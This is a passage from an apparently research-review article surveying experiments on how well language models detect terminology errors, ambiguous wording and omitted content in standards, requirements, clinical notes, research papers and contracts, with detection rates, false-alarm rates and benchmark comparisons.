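The question "Is this correct?" probably causes some of the rejections, because it suggests that something may be wrong. Tuning may also have taught models that raters like reviews to contain criticism, but no experiment on these definitions has tested this.

"Correct" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a definition contains nothing false, or that the definition includes enough to identify exactly the right thing. The shortened definition of demand paging arguably meets the first standard but not the second. Opus 4.6's verdicts seem closer to the first standard, and GPT-5.2's accurate but strict criticisms seem closer to the second. Ejaz and colleagues used a single prompt template, so their results do not show how much the prompt's wording mattered.

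It also matters whether a reviewer knows which term is being defined. A model that has to guess the term from the definition could easily guess wrong, and some of the wrong rejections were based on the wrong concept. That does not explain the error on standby redundancy, because GPT-5.2's explanation referred to a "standby" element, a word that appears in the term but not in its definition. Running the test with and without the terms would show how many rejections happen because the model guessed the wrong term.

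These results narrow the hypothesis but do not refute it. Its claim about behaviour applies to models that have not been asked to look for defects, whereas every prompt in this experiment asked them to. The experiment does rule out a general reluctance to object. It also weakens the idea that pre-training leaves models unable to notice gaps, because five configurations detected at least 87% of the deletions and usually explained them correctly. A closer test would give models the same damaged definitions in an ordinary task, such as explaining the term to a new employee, and count how many mention that something is missing.

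### Terminology in Chinese national standards

Many terminology errors are inconsistencies between a definition and a use of the term many pages later, so a reviewer can't find them by reading definitions one at a time. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* tests whether models can find them in whole documents. Its benchmark, GB/T-Bench, contains 488 Chinese national standards with 7,306 planted errors, or about 15 errors in a document of 133 sections. Fixed rules produced the structural and formatting errors, and language models rewrote passages to create the errors of meaning. Three graduate students then removed faulty items.

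Fourteen models each received complete standards and a list of 25 error types in five groups. Five of the types concern terminology: undefined terms, conflicts with definitions, duplicate terms, defined terms that the standard never uses, and gaps in the numbering of terms.

For each error, the model had to report the section, the group and the exact type. The table gives the share of planted errors that the weakest and strongest model in each group diagnosed correctly.

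| Group of errors | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Document structure | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Match between stated scope and content | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Strength of words such as "shall" and "should" | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Terminology | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| References to other standards | 0.32 | 0.60 |

On average, the models detected only 20% of terminology errors, and 11 of the 14 did worse on this group than on any other. Models that were good at other kinds of review were not reliably good at this one. GPT-5.5 diagnosed 82% of the scope errors but 19% of the terminology errors, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini diagnosed 43% and 25%. The prompt included an instruction to check for undefined terms, so the misses were not due to a lack of instructions.

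The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. If a standard calls the same object a "specimen" in one section and a "test piece" in another, the fault lies in both sections, but a model earns credit only for naming the one on record. The benchmark team seems to have recognised this, because in a separate reviewing system it prompts the model to report the section that a human annotator would most likely choose. For the six models analysed in detail, scores fell at each step from finding the right section to naming the right group and then the right type. But human reviewers, who were scored just as strictly, diagnosed 83% of all the errors, compared with 52% for the best model.

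These misses could come from silent resolution. A model that takes "specimen" and "test piece" to mean the same thing interprets the text as its writer intended, so it reports nothing. But a model could also miss the fault because it never compared the two sections. In the ISO experiment, it was told to judge a single sentence, while here it had to choose which of 133 sections to examine.

The reviewing system gives some support to the second explanation. In one component, an ordinary program indexes every term, recording where it is defined, where it appears and how often it is used. A model then looks for faults in the index. Other components review the whole document, a single group of errors or a single type of error. Together, the components raised GPT-5.5's detection rate across all groups from 0.51 to 0.73. This overall gain does not show how much the index contributed or how much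 the detection of terminology errors improved.

GB/T-Bench says little about false alarms. Its detection rate ignores them, and its combined score multiplies the result by

1 − 0.15 × F / (F + 100)

where F is the number of surplus flags. A reviewer that raised 100 surplus flags on a single standard would lose only 7.5% of its score for that document. The models could therefore be rejecting sound passages as often as they did in the ISO experiment, and the published scores would barely show it.

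### Ambiguity in software requirements

Software requirements are a more direct test of ambiguity, because two programmers who read the same sentence differently will write different programs. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks. In one example, a program must keep strings that contain a given "pattern", which could mean exact text or a regular expression, a formula that matches many different strings. They then asked models whether each version was ambiguous, without asking for any code.

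The models flagged most of the ambiguous tasks, but only around half of their flags were on ambiguous tasks. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous versions, this is what a reviewer would achieve by flagging both equally often. The two rates together reveal how often a model flagged the clear ones:

false-alarm rate = detection rate × (1 / precision − 1)

In one set of tasks with ambiguous words, Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0% of them, and 50.8% of its flags were right (its precision). This implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear originals. GPT-4 flagged 78.7% of the ambiguous tasks with a precision of 55.2%, which implies that it also flagged about 64% of the originals. On a second set, GPT-4's precision was 47.4%, so it flagged the clear versions slightly more often than the ambiguous ones.

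The benchmark may have caused some of these false alarms, because Yang and colleagues removed the examples of input and output from the original tasks, and such examples often clarify what an instruction means. The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and this version of Claude 3.5 from 2024. Still, the results closely match those of the ISO experiment. In both, the models usually found a defect when asked about it directly.

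Telling a programmer only that a task is ambiguous would not help much. On the second set of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97.6% of those with an ambiguous word, but it identified the right words or went on to offer readings or a way to clarify them in only 27.5%. In the other 70.1%, it called the task ambiguous without finding the source. Most of its detections would not count as flags under the stricter definitions.

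The direction of the error can even change within one study. K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Requests*, collected requests from users of the social network Mastodon and the messaging app Signal. One user wanted a private PDF viewer that would not "do other nasty things", which doesn't tell a programmer what to prevent. Two people annotated 100 requests, and GPT-4o then checked 70 of them for missing information. The annotators had judged 40 of those 70 incomplete, but GPT-4o flagged them all.

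K C and colleagues rechecked the 30 apparent false alarms. Four were bug reports that did not belong in the collection. They found GPT-4o's flags reasonable in the other 26 and thought the annotators might have overlooked something. They may be right, since few users who suggest a feature will mention privacy or performance. But flagging every request as incomplete doesn't help developers decide which ones need a reply. Showing GPT-4o six examples, three of them complete requests, reduced its flags only slightly, to about 67 of the 70 requests.

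When the same model, GPT-4o, looked for ambiguous phrases, it seems to have done the opposite and usually reported none. It scored about 0.8 out of 1 for ambiguous grammar, but only 16 of the 100 requests contained any. The study compared GPT-4o's phrases with the annotators' using six measures, from exact agreement to shared words, and all six gave nearly the same score for ambiguous grammar. If GPT-4o had often picked out roughly the right phrase, the looser measures should have given higher scores. Most of the score therefore probably came from requests where it correctly reported nothing.

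At a later step, the researchers gave GPT-4o an annotated defect and the reason it was a problem, and it wrote a suitable clarifying question in 164 of 167 cases. The model evidently had more trouble deciding which passages needed a question than writing one.

A more recent model seems to flag too few problems. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed the quality of software requirements 100 times, with a median accuracy of 74%. It was much better at leaving sound requirements alone than at catching defective ones, and its detection rate varied widely from run to run. Opus 4.6 also tended to flag too little when reviewing the ISO definitions. This could be a trait of these particular models, in which case "models over-reject" is too broad a conclusion. Too many false alarms would still waste a team's time and reduce its trust.

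### Ambiguity in safety arguments

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure, with each claim supported by smaller claims or evidence. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four such cases under several prompts, producing 960 reviews. All four models identified ambiguous claims and inconsistencies, but they overlooked some unsupported claims, and none consistently found every duplicated label.

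In one case, for a pump that delivers painkillers, two different claims had the label G3. The claim that the design prevents overinfusion had no evidence under it, while the claim about underinfusion did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the first. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged the second as well, apparently because it confused the two, and did not mention in that passage that the shared label was a problem.

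The models also objected when the cases referred to documents that the researchers had not supplied. Yu and colleagues count these objections as errors, because the engineers who wrote the cases have the documents. A reader without them would find it useful to know that the review could not check certain claims, but the models were wrong to treat the missing context as a defect in the argument. When a local definition is missing, models tend to do the opposite and raise no objection.

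The study has no answer key, so detection rates cannot be calculated. People rated the reviews for qualities such as usefulness, and one assessor supplied all the final ratings. The models' own scores for the cases are doubtful measurements because agreement between models on individual scores was close to chance level, even though each model's average was near the middle of the five-point scale.

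### Comparing readings instead of asking

Some systems check for ambiguity without asking a model whether the text is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* has a model translate each requirement into formal logic several times. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can be true together, then looks for a situation in which one translation is true and another is false. If it finds one, the translations mean different things, and the requirement may be ambiguous. Because the model isn't asked for a judgment, its tendency to object or keep quiet cannot directly affect the verdict.

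Disagreement between attempts is an imperfect sign of unclear text, however, because attempts also differ when the model makes mistakes. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write five programs for each task, pairs of programs behaved differently 28% of the time on ambiguous tasks from the first set and 14% of the time on clear ones. On the second set, the figures were 31% and 23%.

Agreement between translations can also mislead, because if a model gives one reading nearly all the weight, every translation will follow that reading and the requirement will pass. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) addresses this by using different background knowledge to simulate novice, intermediate and expert readers, then comparing their interpretations. The best of four small models, GPT-4o mini, reached an average recall of 0.75 on two sets of requirements.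 *ClarifySTL* (2026) instead trains separate detectors for vague and ambiguous requirements, which outperformed language models relying on their own knowledge.

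## Experiments in finding what a document leaves out

A reviewer can quote a wrong word, but to report an omission, they have to work out what the document should contain and then check the whole text to confirm that part of it is missing. This may be why every configuration in the ISO experiment detected swapped words more often than deleted phrases. Other experiments have measured how hard omissions are to find in poems, medical notes, answer keys and research papers.

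### Poems with missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by showing them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The 4,302 pairs contained poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. In one pair, the copy left out 121 from the sequence 117, 121, 125, 129, 133. The task was deliberately easy, and a short program could solve every item by comparing the two versions.

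The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6. No model scored above 40 on the code. Mixtral 8x7B scored 14.7 overall, although it can reliably find an odd sentence planted in a text of the same length. Reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens, for prompts that averaged 5,000.

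Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on documents where they had added lines from the Harry Potter books instead of removing lines. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. With lines removed, they scored between 30 and 74 on the poems and between 29 and 36 on the code. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a block of code even to a reader who never sees the original. Adding lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

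Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier parts of a text. At each step the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a key, kᵢ, for every earlier position i. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on each position is

weightᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Attention gives a high weight to positions whose keys match the query. A line missing from the copy has no position there, so it has no key to match. Because the weights always add up to 1, the network still draws on some positions when nothing matches. This may make a failed match harder to detect than a successful one.

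To test this explanation, they put a visible marker wherever they had removed a line.

| Model | No marker | Marker reading "missing line" | Row of underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

The markers helped every model, as they should if the explanation is right. But they also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a human reader too. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 52 even with every gap marked, so much of its trouble must have come from something else, such as matching up the two versions.

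These models are now old, and newer scores are hard to find. The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with a score of 71.2. A current model that can run code could write the comparison program. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can spot a missing step in an argument, because they deleted only whole lines or numbers.

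### Facts missing from clinical notes

Reviewers rarely have a complete original to compare with the text. A more realistic case is the AI scribe, which turns a recorded medical consultation into a note for the patient's file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors. The usual automatic check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice when the note lacks a fact from the transcript, such as an antibiotic allergy.

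The test needed notes with exactly one known gap. The team could not use clinicians' notes unedited as the complete versions, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from their transcripts. The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and each list went through three further model checks. The team repaired the clinicians' notes to match the lists, then removed, added or altered one fact in a repaired note.

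About a third of the facts in the medical notes appeared in more than one place, which made them difficult to remove completely. The models checking the edits accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact.

Eight versions of an LLM judge assessed 495 of these pairs. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured how well each version told the two notes in a pair apart:

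paired discrimination = share of pairs with the flawed note rated lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that rates notes at random scores 0.5. The table shows four of the eight versions. Its last two columns give the share of notes that each version flagged when given one note at a time.

| Judge | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
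|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, verdict, one answer | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, verdict, one answer | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, one answer | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight versions, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four versions had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores on omissions are hardly a failure. The four with that instruction still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

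Ties account for much of this. The judge in the third row gave both notes the same score in 63% of omission pairs, rated the flawed note lower in 27%, and rated the complete note lower in the other 10%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.27 + 0.63 / 2 = 0.585. For the judge in the second row, the two flag rates give a d′ of about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 on deleted phrases in ISO definitions. However, a definition is usually a single sentence, while a consultation note contains dozens of facts.

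The removed fact sometimes still appeared elsewhere in the note. The best version scored 0.69 when nothing was left of the fact, 0.61 when a fragment remained and 0.53 when the note still stated it in full. A judge could reasonably pass a note that still states the fact in full. Fox and colleagues reply that 55 of the 61 surviving statements were under a different heading, where a reader might not look for them. But 37 of the 61 were in the assessment and plan, which contains the doctor's conclusions, so 0.69 is probably the fairest measure of the problem.

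All eight versions used the same GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. On a smaller set of pairs, a large reasoning budget raised the single-score judge's result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Two versions run on a Gemini model scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on added or altered facts.

The best of the eight also did better on real notes from commercial scribes, flagging 29.9% of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of the 174 that a panel had cleared. However, a faulty real note tends to have several problems, so the judge may have been flagging problems other than the omission.

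Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results. Fox is chief executive of Composo, which sells a model for evaluating AI applications, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes healthcare as a particular focus of the company. Composo benefits from a finding that ordinary judges miss omissions and that its own method catches more of them. However, Fox and colleagues disclose this interest, have released the benchmark and prompts, and report that Composo's own production judge scored only 0.518 on omissions. They also cite an independent study of medical chatbots in which judges of completeness performed at chance or slightly above it. A more serious weakness is that no clinician outside the team has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes.

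### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

Changing the instructions helped Composo's production judge detect more omissions, but it still missed three-quarters of them. Its developer had included the line "omissions are NOT errors" in the prompt. Deleting the line did not help, and paired discrimination slipped from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised paired discrimination to 0.556. The judge then flagged 25.6% of notes with an omission, up from 13.1% with the line merely deleted, and its false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. No other wording change improved detection without increasing false alarms.

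Adding completeness to the prompts of the eight judge versions mostly made them flag more notes, both with and without omissions. For the judge that gave a single verdict, detection rose by 31 points and false alarms by 23. Combining eight answers instead of using one raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 on average.

Fox and colleagues then tried GEPA, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reading about the mistakes that prompt caused. The best new prompt for the strongest of the eight versions gained 0.004 on consultations the search had not used, far less than the variation between runs. A prompt from an earlier search had flagged 2 of 22 complete notes (9%) during development, but it flagged 22% of complete notes in the main test.

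Prompt optimisation failed, but the search tested every prompt on a judge with its reasoning turned off, so the result covers only that setting. The prompt from the earlier search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, which the judge needs space to do. When Fox and colleagues later gave it that space, the same prompt's score rose from 0.546 to 0.669. Checking notes fact by fact was the only approach that clearly helped.

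### Testing only what one can name

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* argues that omissions survive review because a reviewer can test only the items it can name. Suppose the minutes of a meeting list Ada, Ben and Carol as present, and a reviewer can ask a perfectly reliable witness whether any named person was there. If Ben was away, asking about Ben exposes the mistake. If the list is right about all three but leaves someone out, the reviewer can find the omission only by naming the missing person.

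| Question to the witness | Answer if only those three came | Answer if Dana came too |
|---|---|---|
| Was Ada there? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Ben there? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Carol there? | Yes | Yes |
| Was Dana there? | No | Yes |

The first three answers are the same in both cases, so the reviewer can check every name on the list without learning whether the list is complete. To find out, the reviewer has to ask about Dana, which requires thinking of Dana first. In general, let W be the written list and let T₁ and T₂ be two possible true lists. If T₁ ∩ W = T₂ ∩ W, the reviewer cannot tell which of the two is correct by asking about members of W.

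A reviewer can sometimes notice an omission anyway. If only six people work in the office, the reviewer can ask about all of them. If the caterer served four lunches, the reviewer knows that someone is missing, though not who. The reviewer may also guess Dana's name. Still, checking the names on a list can't prove that the list is complete.

A review process that only strikes out entries therefore tends to leave a document with omissions. Each round can remove wrong entries but cannot restore missing ones, and a careless reviewer will also strike out correct entries.

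The study measured the asymmetry by having three Qwen2.5 models correct lists of synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Some lists included two wrong words, some were missing two correct ones, and the rest were unchanged.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Needless additions per unchanged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
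| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but mostly by adding words to every list. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of the additions counted as needless may have been correct. Each of the three models also removed an average of at least one correct word per unchanged list.

A second test avoided the uncertainty about synonyms. GPT-5.1 was given 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfy the rule. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones. But when the list was already correct, it still proposed removing words 64% of the time and adding words 54% of the time. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the margin of error for the 9 points includes zero.

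### Is this a fact about models or about any reviewer?

The naming argument applies to people as much as to models, but it cannot explain GPT-5.1's trouble with the 15 words, which were all on the page. In AbsenceBench, too, the prompt contained the original poem, and in the clinical test the transcript contained every removed fact. In all these tests, the models could have checked the source item by item, but they either did not do this or did it badly. That part of the problem seems to come from the models or from how people prompt them. Fox and colleagues mention a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is consistent with this.

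Reasoning can remove some of the difficulty. When GPT-5.1 had to work out for itself which words satisfied the rule, turning on its reasoning mode raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98, presumably because it could apply the rule to each word in turn. Reasoning also helped Claude Opus 4.8 write tests for computer programs, a task with no such rule, but it did not help GPT-5.1 on that task.

The argument is stronger when the reviewer has no source, as when someone sends a report and asks for comments. The candidates for missing content then have to come from background knowledge. An editor of medical papers knows that a drug trial report should include the number of patients who dropped out, and looks for it. Models have a lot of this knowledge too, but in the ISO experiment they sometimes used it to fill a gap instead of reporting that the content was missing.

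### Unsupported claims in research papers

A claim that lacks evidence should be easier to catch than a missing fact, because the reviewer can tell from the claim what evidence to look for. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted such claims in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. A model extracted each paper's main finding, the conclusions that support it and the results behind those conclusions, then edited the paper to break one of the links between them. In one paper, the claim that a system outperformed text-only baselines and earlier speech models became a claim that it outperformed "all existing models", which the experiments do not show. Other edits turned a correlation into a cause, added an invented result to a conclusion, or weakened a result while leaving the conclusion that depended on it. Most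 of these edits left a claim without enough support, though few deleted anything.

The edits produced 391 flawed versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. Twelve automatic reviewing systems then reviewed the papers. If a system detects the flaws, its reviews of the flawed versions should contain more comments on soundness, fewer positive remarks and lower scores than its reviews of the harmless versions.

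None of the twelve showed a significant difference on any of these measures. To check that the measures worked, Dycke and Gurevych wrote an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and always lowered the score, and it differed significantly on all three. They summarised the size of each difference as

z = |average change for flawed versions − average change for harmless versions| / standard deviation for harmless versions

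and averaged it over the three measures. The artificial reviewer scored 1.70. The highest of the real systems, Reviewer2, scored 0.13, and GPT-4.1 with a generic prompt scored 0.08.

The systems may still have noticed an occasional flaw. The reviews varied so much that a system that mentioned the flaw in one paper out of twenty would score about the same on these measures as one that never did. When a paper was given a harmless edit, the reviews from before and after had between 27% and 57% of their comments in common. Human annotators judged that 90% of the planted edits damaged a paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly about which ones did. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now well behind the best.

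An earlier study found that GPT-4o mini detects about 40% of the errors in papers. Dycke and Gurevych think the difference comes from the kind of error. A reviewer can spot a wrong formula from memory, but it has to compare parts of the paper to spot an unsupported conclusion.

The clinical judges were good at catching altered facts, but these paper reviewers barely responded to altered claims. The judges had a narrow question and a transcript to check against, while the reviewers had to assess a whole paper and could fill a review with comments about novelty or presentation. Most review requests are more like the paper reviewers' task, and the result fits the hypothesis that models usually respond as though a text were sound unless the user asks about the defect.

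### From missing text to unclear terms

The attention explanation doesn't apply to "attendance" in the clinic report, because an ambiguous word is on the page, where a model can attend to it and a reviewer can quote it. The naming argument does apply, because the word's second meaning is not on the page. A reviewer who takes "attendance" to mean people can check every sentence against that reading and find nothing wrong. To notice that it could mean visits, the reviewer has to come up with that meaning themselves.

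This should not be hard for an everyday word, because a model learns the common senses in pre-training. A local definition the model hasn't seen, like that of "Trademarks" in the distribution agreement, is much more like an omission, because rereading the clause would not reveal it. An undefined label such as "readiness index" is closer to the markers in AbsenceBench.

If this is right, models should flag undefined labels most often, ambiguous everyday words less often and unseen local definitions least. No one appears to have tested this by planting all three in the same documents. The detection rates for omissions are a poor substitute for such a test because the clinical judges had to compare a note with a whole transcript, while a reviewer of the clinic report only has to think of a second meaning for one word.

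## Experiments with missing definitions and invented terms

Wu and Xiao tested how models handle familiar words with local definitions by asking questions that depend on those definitions without providing them. Other groups have instead used invented diseases, species and legal concepts, so that the model has no established meaning to rely on.

### Questions that depend on a definition

One question was whether the distributor in the agreement described earlier must report a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A. The reporting clause covers only the names in that exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. The same happened with a question about how long the required insurance had to stay in force under a contract that defines "Term" as the period from its signing date to its end date.

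The person who drafted the reporting clause could expect anyone reading the whole agreement to know the definition. But many AI systems search a long document and pass the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition 29% to 44% of the time.

The questions come from four sources. A language model drafted each question, its four answer options and the answer key. Two other models then checked 20 questions from each source against the original text.

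| Source of the terms | Questions | Keys that both checking models supported |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group | 761 | 18 of 20 |
| Commercial contracts | 1,500 | 13 of 20 |
| Glossaries of 35 Reddit communities | 1,391 | 3 of 20 |
| Documentation of a decentralised exchange, which trades cryptocurrency without a central operator | 379 | 5 of 20 |

Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory, because the sources often allow more than one answer. The made-up vocabulary gives the cleanest results.

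GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, both from OpenAI, and DeepSeek Flash answered the questions with and without definitions. DeepSeek Flash was version V4 for the made-up vocabulary and V4.1 for later tests. To check that the models could apply a definition at all, Wu and Xiao also gave them 1,244 human-written items that each state a new meaning for a word. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, so both can use a definition when they have one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63.0%.

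### Familiar words cause the most errors

The made-up vocabulary contains common words with a new meaning, invented words, and words with their usual meaning. Wu and Xiao assigned each term to one of these types before generating any text. The table shows how often two models chose a wrong answer when they weren't given the definition, on the 456 questions that both answered.

| Type of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
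|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so both models must have worked out many of the invented words from the surrounding text or the answer options. They did much worse on the redefined common words, even though they had the same clues. This suggests that knowing a word's usual meaning makes a new meaning harder to infer, much as background knowledge interfered when models reviewed the shortened ISO definitions.

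Redefining a common word raised the error rate by 32 percentage points for GPT-6-astra and 29 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with using the word in its usual meaning, which needs no special definition. GPT-6-astra is better at reading overall, but a hidden redefinition raised its error rate by at least as much.

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the made-up vocabulary questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. The models may interpret questions in similar ways. Hard questions would also produce this overlap, as would mistakes in the answer key, which would cause correct answers from any model to be marked wrong.

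### Errors that repeat

Users sometimes ask a model the same question several times to see whether its answer changes. Wu and Xiao tested this check only on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model first answered all 761 questions at temperature 0, which makes it choose its most probable output. It then answered each question ten more times at temperature 1, which draws answers at random according to their probabilities.

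The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these (41%), all ten later answers repeated the same wrong choice, which Wu and Xiao call a stable error. A majority vote over the ten answers was still wrong on 142 of the 229 questions. It failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined common words, compared with 43% of those on words used in their usual meaning.

Oddly, all ten later answers were correct on 61 of the 229 questions. If the model replies with a single letter and its most probable letter is wrong, the correct letter has a probability of at most one half, so ten correct draws in a row should happen less than once in a thousand tries. The two runs therefore probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the software serving the model. These 61 questions also make up most of the 87 errors that voting corrected, so voting itself may help even less than it appears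 to. The stable errors are not in doubt, because the model gave the same wrong answer in both runs.

### Whether low confidence gives a warning

A wrong answer would do less harm if the model were visibly less sure of it. Wu and Xiao measured this with AUROC, which shows how well a score ranks wrong answers above correct ones. If d is a measure of doubt, such as 100 minus the model's stated confidence, then

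AUROC = P(d for a wrong answer > d for a correct answer) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

where the wrong answer and the correct answer are each picked at random. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidence 95, 80 and 70, and two wrong ones with confidence 90 and 60. This makes six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The wrong answer at 60 has lower confidence than all three correct ones, and the wrong answer at 90 has lower confidence than only one of them. The model was less sure of the wrong answer in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A score of 1 means that every wrong answer came with more doubt than every correct one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

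The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the 456 shared questions.

| Type of word | Disagreement among ten answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Word in its usual meaning | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All questions | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Neither signal was distinguishable from chance on redefined common words. This fits the earlier calculation about word senses, in which a model that gives nearly all its weight to the usual meaning has little uncertainty. Stated confidence was more informative about invented words, but still far from reliable.

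Without definitions, TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model designed to report its own confidence, did only slightly better. Its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.66 on the made-up vocabulary, Reddit and contract questions. With a short explanation of each term, it rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. Jev's confidence was therefore a useful warning only once the model had most of the missing information. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two sets of scores are based on different errors.

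Wu and Xiao predicted errors much better when they used the answer key. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned probabilities to the four options without seeing the definition, and a question scored higher when the answer in the key received less probability. This score ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.85. It can help someone choose difficult test questions, but it can't warn a user whose question has no key. The score also worked well for words used in their usual meaning, so it mostly measures general difficulty.

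### What a definition repairs

Wu and Xiao then gave DeepSeek Flash one of three kinds of help: the definition from the source, a short explanation that a model wrote from the source, or an explanation that DeepSeek itself wrote when given the subject area but not the source. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No help | Source definition | Explanation from the source | Model's own explanation |
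|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabulary (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossary terms (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange terms (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

On the made-up vocabulary, giving the model the source definition corrected 209 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. Using the model's own explanation instead corrected 86 and made 79 wrong, a net gain of only 7. Asking a model to define its terms before it answers may produce a confident definition without making the answer more accurate. The definition could still help a user who knows the document and can spot a mistake in it.

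Some of the improvement may come from matching words. A simple program that picked the option sharing the most words with the source definition found the answer marked correct on 69% of the shared questions. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where word matching failed for all three kinds of help. The source definition still raised accuracy on these from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4%.

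Definitions helped less with the contracts. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on the 1,500 contract questions rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. Adding the definition corrected 163 of its 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. One answer depended on an exhibit redacted from the contract, so the definition alone could not settle it. On a separate set of 671 contract questions that Wu and Xiao built around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. The gain on the 1,500 questions was probably smaller because those questions required more than the definition and because the answer keys contained mistakes.

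### What forced answers leave open

The study supports the claim that models fall back on usual meanings, but it doesn't show how often they do so without telling the reader. Every question had four answer options, none of which was that a definition was missing, so a model that noticed the problem couldn't report it. In a written answer, GPT-6-astra might have flagged that it was taking "Trademarks" in the ordinary sense. The near-chance confidence scores suggest that DeepSeek V4 Flash would seldom have flagged this, but this is indirect evidence about one model.

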